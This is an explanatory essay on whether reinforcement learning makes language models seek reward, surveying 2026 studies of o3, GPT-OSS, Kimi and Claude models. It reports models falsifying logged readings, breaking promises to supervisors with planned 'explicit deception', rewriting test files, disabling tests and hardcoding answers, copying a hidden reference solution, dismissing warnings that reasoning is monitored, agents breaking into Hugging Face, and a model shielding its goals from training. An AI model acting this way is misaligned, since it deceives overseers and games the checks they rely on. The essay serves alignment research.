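For each starting value of p, there may be a critical number of environments above which thinking about reward takes over. If only the habit transfers, this number is about 1,200 when p starts at 0.001. It is about 12,000 when p starts at 0.0001, because a habit ten times rarer needs ten times as many environments to grow at the same rate. The critical number therefore forms a nearly straight line when plotted against the starting p on logarithmic scales. If the skill of using the habit also transfers fully, 500 environments are enough when p starts at 0.001.

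*Physics of RL* also simulates up to 10,000 environments that differ in starting point and ease of learning, and learning transfers more between similar environments. Adding environments still favoured thinking about reward, as long as it helped on average and transferred at least as well as local skill. The essay's main hypothesis is therefore that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. In CoinRun, by contrast, varying the coin's position weakened the proxy goal.

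### Objections to the model

The table's last row illustrates an objection from a commenter on *Physics of RL*, who pointed out that arithmetic probably transfers very well between tasks without being a form of reward-seeking. Someone agreed and guessed that the same is true of most abstract reasoning skills that developers want. This is a serious problem for the hypothesis, because if just 1% of local skill transfers, adding environments also speeds up the learning of local skill. In this example, no number of environments would then be enough for thinking about reward to take over.

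The same commenter wanted the equations to account for the drawbacks of thinking about reward. A model that thinks about its grader still has to write the code, so if those thoughts help only a model that already codes well, training could improve its coding instead. Thinking also takes time. If a penalty for long answers lowers the model's score by 0.05 whenever it thinks about reward, this hardly matters while the habit has an advantage of 0.3, but once both skills are close to 1, the penalty outweighs the advantage. The commenter added that training could still favour reward-seeking, since one general skill might be easier to learn than a thousand local ones.

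Other assumptions bias the equations against reward-seeking. For example, they assume that learning to code better doesn't improve an AI's coding while it is thinking about reward. The author considers this unrealistic and expects that correcting it would make reward-seeking easier to reach. Another commenter suggested that thinking about reward could help an AI discover good strategies it wouldn't otherwise try, though narrower drives might do this just as well.

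Perhaps the most important assumption is that a model can earn full reward without thinking about it. This may fail, as in Geodesic's example, if some tests are faulty. Honest work might then never earn more than 0.8, while a model that thinks about the grader could earn 1. With the skills fixed at those levels, thinking about reward would grow from 0.1% to half of all episodes in about 5,000 units of time in one environment, or in about 5 if the habit transferred fully across 1,000 environments. Local skill could no longer catch up, so the habit would eventually become dominant even without transfer. Flaws in the reward may therefore matter more than the number of environments.

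### Tests of the selection equations

Nobody has yet tested the full model. *Physics of RL* proposes an experiment to do so. Researchers would first use finetuning to make thoughts about reward more common, and choose environments where such thoughts help. They would then train on each environment separately, measure how far the habit of thinking about reward and the skills transfer, and check whether training on many environments at once lets a rarer habit take over.

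The basic selection equation has some support from a large training run. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses an equation of the same form to predict how common a behaviour will become under GRPO:

dL/dt ≈ 2κη·g·π(1 − π)

In this equation, L is the log-odds of the behaviour, π is the share of answers that contain it, and g is how much better those answers score than the alternatives, in standard deviations. The constant κη sets the speed of learning. For the same g, a behaviour found in half of all answers gains log-odds about 25 times as fast as one found in 1%.

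Reflection AI fitted the constant to a single run and measured everything else before reinforcement learning began. A related equation for reward predicted how much each part of the reward would rise across 318 runs, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains. Predictions based only on the best score the model could reach in several attempts had a correlation of 0.46. The equation for behaviours correctly predicted whether certain kinds of misbehaviour would grow or shrink under different reward functions.

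This is good evidence that a behaviour's starting frequency and its advantage under the reward together predict a lot about what training does. But Reflection AI applied the equations to visible habits, such as unnecessary formatting, which a grader can count. A thought about reward may leave no trace in an answer, and the same answer can come from several motivations. Researchers need another way to detect such thoughts, such as changing what a model believes its grader wants. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) does this for early and late versions of o3, and finds some evidence that the model's dependence on those beliefs grew during reinforcement learning.

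## Measuring whether language models follow the grader, 2026

Reasoning models such as o3 write out their reasoning before they answer, and o3 sometimes reasons about what will score its answer. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (March 2026), Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research and Jenny Nitishinskaya of OpenAI looked for when in training this began. They studied a part of o3's training that rewarded capability and came before any safety training. They define metagaming as reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the task's scenario, whether or not the model is right about it.

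Researchers gave successive versions of the model a set of alignment tests. In one, the model must log readings that are over a limit, and it can avoid a penalty by falsifying them. During this stretch of training, the share of answers in which the model remarked that it might be in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although it wasn't being trained on alignment tests at the time. The share stayed at zero in capability tests, so the model hadn't just started saying this everywhere. Metagaming in the broader sense became more common in both kinds of test.

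Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase, because in the log task metagaming rose steadily while the length of the reasoning hardly changed. Incentives seem to matter more. Signs that the model was thinking about evaluation became more common during training in a quiz where it learned that a high score would stop its deployment, but not in a version where a low score would stop it.

The model also searched its files for a grader more often. It began using words like "watchers" and "scoreboard" for whatever it imagined was assessing it, which the researchers noticed only after a lot of reading. Successful reward hacking stayed very rare during this stretch of training, so it is unlikely to be the main reason o3 came to think about graders. Working out what a grader checks also helps with honest work, and *Physics of RL* predicts that this habit can spread if it helps on average across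 many tasks.

The training that followed, which included safety training, reduced metagaming in the log task from 54.9% to 2.7% of answers and misbehaviour from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI couldn't tell whether the released model behaved well for better reasons or had only stopped writing its metagaming down. In the quiz, however, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5% and misbehaviour from 1.7% to 10.8%. In more recent samples of ordinary use, reviewers confirmed metagaming in only about 0.01% of conversations with OpenAI's coding assistant and 0.03% of ChatGPT's replies.

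### An odd number or an even reward

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple task in which an instruction conflicted with a reward. A late checkpoint of o3 (a copy saved near the end of the same stretch of training) was asked for a random odd number, but a stray-looking block of data in the prompt mentioned a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should give an even number, and answered 4.

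Researchers tried many versions of this conflict, and the late checkpoint followed the reward hint more often than either an early checkpoint or the released o3. The late checkpoint still followed the hint when they encoded it in a deliberately obscure programming language, and sometimes even when they said outright that following it would be misaligned. When they warned the checkpoint that people would read its reasoning, it sometimes treated the warning as a bluff.

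This comes close to Turner's choice between the reward and the task, but the model may instead have treated the block of data as a second instruction, or the whole prompt as a trick question.

### Setting the grader against somebody else

Ordinary good behaviour is also hard to interpret. If users want working code and the grader rewards working code, a model that aims to score well with the grader will write the same program as one that aims to please users. The two models will behave differently only where the grader rewards something other than what users want.

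An experimenter could state a conflict in the prompt, but capable models are suspicious of such statements. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* reports that GPT-5.5 recognised one stated conflict between grader and users as a test, and sided with the users. It could have done so out of loyalty to users, or because it guessed that the testers would reward that choice.

Højmark and his co-authors, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore changed the models' beliefs by synthetic document finetuning, as Samuel Marks and colleagues had done with their invented quirks. The new beliefs concerned three choices of style in Python code: whether to build a list with a comprehension (a compact one-line expression) or a loop over several lines, whether to use single or double quotation marks, and whether to catch errors or let the program stop. None of these choices has a correct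 answer, so a model has little reason to care about them other than somebody else's preference.

The first version of the test changed one belief at a time. It failed because models shifted by about the same amount whichever authority the documents described, so the researchers couldn't tell from the shift whom a model was trying to please. For example, they had trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership. When they taught it that EU law preferred comprehensions, it reasoned that the leadership must agree with the law, and used comprehensions.

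The version that worked uses two copies of the same model. One copy reads documents in which the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops, and the other reads documents in which the preferences are reversed. The first copy should write many more comprehensions than the second if the model follows the grader, but about as many if it merely picks up whatever style it has read about.

The researchers set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, an invented EU regulation that they expected models to care about least. Each side of a conflict had about 4,600 documents, such as internal memos, news articles and training manuals. The documents described what each authority wanted but never how an AI had responded, so that a model could not copy the response.

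### The gap in log-odds

The simplest measure is the difference between the two copies in percentage points. The researchers also report it in log-odds:

Δ = ln(R₁/(1 − R₁)) − ln(R₂/(1 − R₂))

Here R₁ is the share of answers that use comprehensions when the grader prefers them and the rival authority prefers loops, and R₂ is the share when the preferences are reversed. Suppose R₁ is 80% and R₂ is 30%. The odds of a comprehension are then 4 to 1 in the first case and 3 to 7 in the second, and the natural logarithms of these odds are 1.39 and −0.85. The gap between the logarithms is 2.2, so the odds are about nine times as high when the grader prefers comprehensions. The gap is positive when the answers follow the grader more than the rival, and negative when they follow the rival more.

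Log-odds help when a model already uses a style nearly always or nearly never. A rise from 95% to 99% and a rise from 50% to 54% are both four points, but the first is a gap of 1.65 and the second only 0.16. (To avoid infinite values at 0% and 100%, the researchers add one imaginary answer of each kind to every count.)

### Models built to please a known authority

Nobody knows whom a model like o3 is trying to please, so the researchers first tried the method on models whose aim they knew. They put GPT-OSS 120b in a simulated workplace where users, a grader and OpenAI's leadership wanted different things, and told it to act for one of them. They kept the runs in which it did, had it rewrite its reasoning so that pleasing this authority appeared to be its own aim, and trained a copy to imitate the result. They did this once for each authority.

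On short Python tasks, the method identified the right authority for all three models. For the grader-pleasing model, the gap between grader and users on comprehensions was 81 points. The method worked less well for the user-pleasing model, which it measured as slightly favouring the grader in the other three sets of tasks. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* attributes this to the model rather than the method. GPT-OSS already favoured the grader before this training, and it had learned the user-pleasing persona least well. Training had still moved the gap towards users. The explanation is plausible, but it implies that the change in a gap is more trustworthy than its absolute size.

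Imitating examples taught the grader-pleasing model to do what it believes graders reward. This shows that imitation can be the final step in making a model seek reward, which the Llama version of Marks and colleagues' experiment had left in doubt. GPT-OSS had already been through reinforcement learning, though, so this isn't a case of reward-seeking without any reward training.

### From early to late in o3's training

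The researchers then applied the method to four checkpoints from o3's capability training. They made 36 finetuned copies of each checkpoint, covering every combination of authority pair, style and direction, and tested them on 14 sets of coding tasks. On average, the gap in the grader's favour over users, leadership and EU law grew between the early and late checkpoints. The gaps among those three changed comparatively little.

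The increase was clear on short Python tasks and on a task about promises. It was smaller on longer programming exercises and on ethical dilemmas, where some pairings showed no reliable increase. Højmark and his co-authors don't know why, though the models may have recalled the documents less often in those settings. The researchers also checked whether later checkpoints had learned the documents better or reasoned for longer, and concluded that neither adequately explained the increase.

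The style experiments show which way a model leans but not how much it would give up, because it loses nothing by choosing one style of quotation mark over another. The promise task is a harder test. An agent can finish its programming job only with a restricted editing tool. To get access to the tool, it must promise a supervisor never to use it, so it can finish the job only by breaking its word. One set of documents described the grader as rewarding task completion by any means and OpenAI's leadership as demanding honesty. The other set swapped these demands.

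| Checkpoint | Promises broken if the grader rewards finishing | Promises broken if the grader rewards honesty | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 | 0.75 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 | 4.2 |

Before it had read any documents, the late checkpoint broke its promise nearly as often as in the 87% condition. Learning that OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty hardly changed its behaviour, but learning that the grader demanded it cut the rate to 9%. In one run, the model recalled that the leadership treated a broken commitment as a failure, worked out that the grader would run unit tests, and planned what it called "explicit deception".

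Højmark and colleagues found the same pattern in a second task, where the model had to falsify regulatory reports to avoid bad consequences. One weakness is that the documents in this experiment described situations much like the promise task, in which a rule blocks the job and an agent can covertly break the rule. The late checkpoint may partly have been applying the documents' content, but the early checkpoint was given the same documents and responded much less.

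### Models trained to cheat

If the method measures a general tendency to follow the grader, models that have learned to cheat should score higher on it. Redwood Research supplied two such models, based on GPT-OSS 120b and Kimi K2.5, that had learned during reinforcement learning to rewrite the files that tested their code. In short Python tasks, the GPT-OSS model's gap on comprehensions, averaged over the three rival authorities, was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model. For Kimi, the gap rose only from 2 to 15.

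The invented documents never mentioned the exploits, so a habit of editing test files would not by itself make a model write comprehensions to please a grader. Redwood also had the impression that the GPT-OSS model learned to seek reward faster than the Kimi model and reasoned about it more openly, which is consistent with GPT-OSS's larger gap. But in one of the four sets of tasks, Kimi's gaps were small or negative and very uncertain.

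This result seems to conflict with Yudelson and Ivanov's conclusion that the same two base models, when trained to cheat, mostly learned a set of tricks. Both could be true if the tendency to please the grader is broad but weak. A model might use the grader's preferred style, which takes no effort, but not search a maze's files for a way to raise its score.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* describes several limits of its method. The evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from one run of one model family, and mostly from short tasks. The researchers had to adjust the documents and training many times before the method worked, so a gap of zero in a new model might mean only that the finetuning failed. Some documents may be more believable than others, which could favour one authority over another, though this wouldn't explain a change between checkpoints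 trained on the same documents. The models might also give more weight to an untested authority, such as OpenAI's published rules for its models. A more capable model might notice that its beliefs had been altered and hide its preferences.

### Turner's conditions

The late o3 checkpoint's 87% does not meet Turner's threshold, a preference for reward over the task more than 70% of the time, because it comes from a different choice. Breaking the promise was the only way to finish the job, so reward and the task both favoured breaking it, and the model sacrificed its word and the leadership's approval rather than the task. The style experiments don't set reward against the task either, since the model completes the task either way. The request for an odd number does, but Turner requires varied tasks, and that one is trivial.

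Turner's condition that the behaviour come from standard reinforcement learning is easier to meet. o3 was trained that way, and the documents described what graders reward without telling the model to obey them. But Turner also requires that the model interfere with its reward, and the paired-belief experiments did not test whether o3 would. Some checkpoints searched for the grading script and read it, which is not the same as changing it. Redwood's models come closer because they rewrote their own tests, but they had earned reward for doing so.

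The findings therefore don't meet Turner's criteria for a reward optimiser. They still fit poorly with the 2022 essay's expectation that trained agents would care about reward only a little, as most people do. In the promise task, the grader's wishes outweighed both a promise and the wishes of the model's developers. The measurement also can't distinguish a model that pursues reward as an end from one that pursues it as a means.

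### Grader awareness inside Claude

A model could think about its grader without writing anything down. Anthropic looked for such unspoken thoughts in the training transcripts of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and then in two later models. For the later models it used a natural language autoencoder, a tool that turns a network's internal activity at a given word into a short English description. Its descriptions sometimes contain made-up details, so they are clues to what the model associates with its situation rather than a transcript of its thoughts.

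Anthropic sampled tens of thousands of Claude Opus 4.8's training episodes and decoded 50 random points in each into descriptions. In about 5% of episodes, a description referred to a grader although neither the prompt nor the model had mentioned grading. An AI classifier judged that the model was adapting its behaviour to exploit the grader in 0.5% of all episodes, including some whose prompts did mention grading. Anthropic doesn't trust the method to give precise rates, and thinks 5% could be too low because the method examined so little of each transcript.

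For the June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which share the same weights, Anthropic divided its coding environments by how easily a model could exploit the AI judge that graded the work. Grader awareness was much more common in the easily exploited environments, where it also increased during training. Most of it was a passive belief that the work would be graded. In one case, though, the model found the task's reference solution in the project's history, copied from it, and presented the result as ordinary engineering. The decoded description referred to reasoning that had to look like "good engineering practice".

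Anthropic then tested whether this awareness affects what the model does. Its researchers found directions in the network's activity that correspond to being graded, and subtracted them while the model worked. The model was then less likely to flag small decisions as judgement calls, praise its own conduct, or announce that it was following instructions. Anthropic believes its graders had encouraged all three habits. The researchers saw no large increase in misaligned behaviour. The analysis used a different version of Mythos 5 from the final one, and the two could differ considerably.

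This is better evidence than a correlation, because changing the representation changed the behaviour. But as with the cheese channels in the maze network, the edit shows only that the model uses its representation of being graded, not that it has a good grade as a goal. The habits involved are also quite superficial.

### What agents wanted with the scoring

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR investigated the agents' behaviour and reasoning, and reported in August that they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored, more than to steal the answers. An agent that wanted a high score would need to know this, and breaking into a company's systems takes more than repeating a method it has already learned. It is less clear whether the agents wanted a high score for its own sake, or would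 have given up the task to get one.

Attention to training can also serve some other goal. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, Apollo Research reported in October 2026 that the model occasionally reasons, unprompted, about how its actions in training will shape future models. It seemed to be protecting goals that it believed its developers wanted it to have. This resembles the robot in Turner's 2022 thought experiment, which leaves the button alone because it foresees how pressing it would change its future choices. Apollo warns that the same reasoning could preserve bad goals just as well as good ones.

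### Reflexes and pursuit

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist finds such evidence puzzling. METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated at a higher rate than any other public model it had tested the same way, but nostalgebraist used Sol for programming almost every day and never noticed it cheating. A model that always pursued reward should be close to useless in ordinary work, because it would keep looking for graders and answer keys that don't exist.

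To explain this, nostalgebraist distinguishes between a reflex and the flexible pursuit of reward, either of which reinforcement learning can produce. A reflex is a behaviour that used to earn reward and now appears whatever the evidence, while flexible pursuit of reward changes as the evidence changes. Suppose the trash robot has learned to hold up each can so that the person with the button can see it. If it keeps doing this after that person has visibly gone home, it has a reflex. It is pursuing reward if it starts sorting the cans after learning that a new person now presses the button only for recycling.

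On this account, nearly all the irritating habits people see in everyday use are reflexes. A user can convince Claude Fable 5 that a phrase doesn't impress anyone, and Fable will explain very well why it doesn't, then use it again. Models actually pursue reward mainly when a situation looks like a graded episode, meaning a self-contained task with a definite end and a hidden score. They can usually recognise such a situation, and nostalgebraist thinks they can apply the skills they learned there to ordinary work without also cheating.

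Schoen replied that this picture was wrong and that evidence against it was accumulating from several models. Other people do see models cheat in everyday programming, and Schoen thought nostalgebraist gave too much weight to personal experience. Schoen also took the paired-belief results to show that models adapt to what they think the grader will reward. nostalgebraist already accepted this, and answered that the essay's claim was only about where such behaviour appears. Schoen considered that far weaker than what the essay had seemed to claim.

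The weaker claim is hard to dispute. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* itself treats reward-seeking as a property of a model in a certain kind of situation, and Anthropic found that Mythos 5's representations of grading were less active in deployment than in the relevant training environments. In the promise experiment, o3's behaviour changed when its belief did, so a fixed reflex cannot be the full explanation. But the behaviour changed after finetuning on thousands of documents, and nostalgebraist's distinction is about how a model responds to evidence it meets while working. The odd-number task tests this better, although its hint is suspiciously easy to find.

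It is less clear that the difference in behaviour comes from whether a task looks graded. One reader suggested that the length of a run matters more, because agents in tests usually work alone for hours, while a programmer checks on an agent every few minutes. That reader had left a model to work until several hundred tests passed, and came back to find that it had disabled some of them and hardcoded answers to others. Another thought that models cheat as a last resort when they are stuck. A third suggested that everyday helpfulness also comes from reinforcement learning, with realistic prompts and graders whose criteria are hard to guess. Good behaviour would then be the easiest way to score well, and a model could be pursuing reward in both settings. Nostalgebraist's example doesn't distinguish between these explanations, because a conversation about software design is short and supervised,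 and has no answer key.

### A different fault from each training signal

Steven Byrnes, who had earlier compared the brain to an actor-critic system, responded to nostalgebraist by suggesting that each of the several signals developers use to train a language model produces a different, recognisable kind of misbehaviour.

| Training signal | Expected fault | Byrnes's example |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of text | Any human vice found in the text | Microsoft's Bing chatbot of 2023, which urged a journalist to leave his wife |
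| Approval from people | Flattery | A sycophantic version of GPT-4o |
| An automatic check | Ruthlessly literal pursuit of a passing result | The Hugging Face break-in |
| Approval from another AI | Trickery that makes work look better than it is | Recent models that oversell their results |

A model trained with all four could show a different fault in each context. It might try to work out whether a program or an AI judge will score its answer, then look for a loophole if it expects a program, or make its work look better than it is if it expects a judge. This would explain both the cheating in tests and the milder faults in everyday use, and reward would influence the model in both.

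Byrnes relies on other people's reports of these models and presents the scheme as rough. A reader pointed out that imitation alone doesn't explain why the Bing chatbot behaved so much worse than others of its time. Another doubted that the second and fourth signals are different, because people who grade long answers often follow written criteria too. Byrnes replied that some tricks work on both people and AI judges, but not all do.

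Some experiments also don't fit the table neatly. MacDiarmid and colleagues' model learned to beat automatic checks and then began to help malicious users, which looks more like a fault from the first row. Byrnes could answer that reinforcement learning brought out something the model had already learned from text, as MacDiarmid and colleagues suspect. The grader-pleasing version of GPT-OSS learned behaviour from the last two rows by imitation. Byrnes allows for this, since a model that imitates examples of ruthless optimisation can become ruthless itself. But then nobody can reliably tell from a fault which signal caused it.

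The paired-belief method could test the scheme's main prediction. Researchers could teach one copy of a model that a program will score its work and another copy that an AI judge will score it, then give both the same task with a loophole in the tests and a report to write at the end. If Byrnes is right, the first copy should exploit the loophole more often, and the second should exaggerate more in its report.
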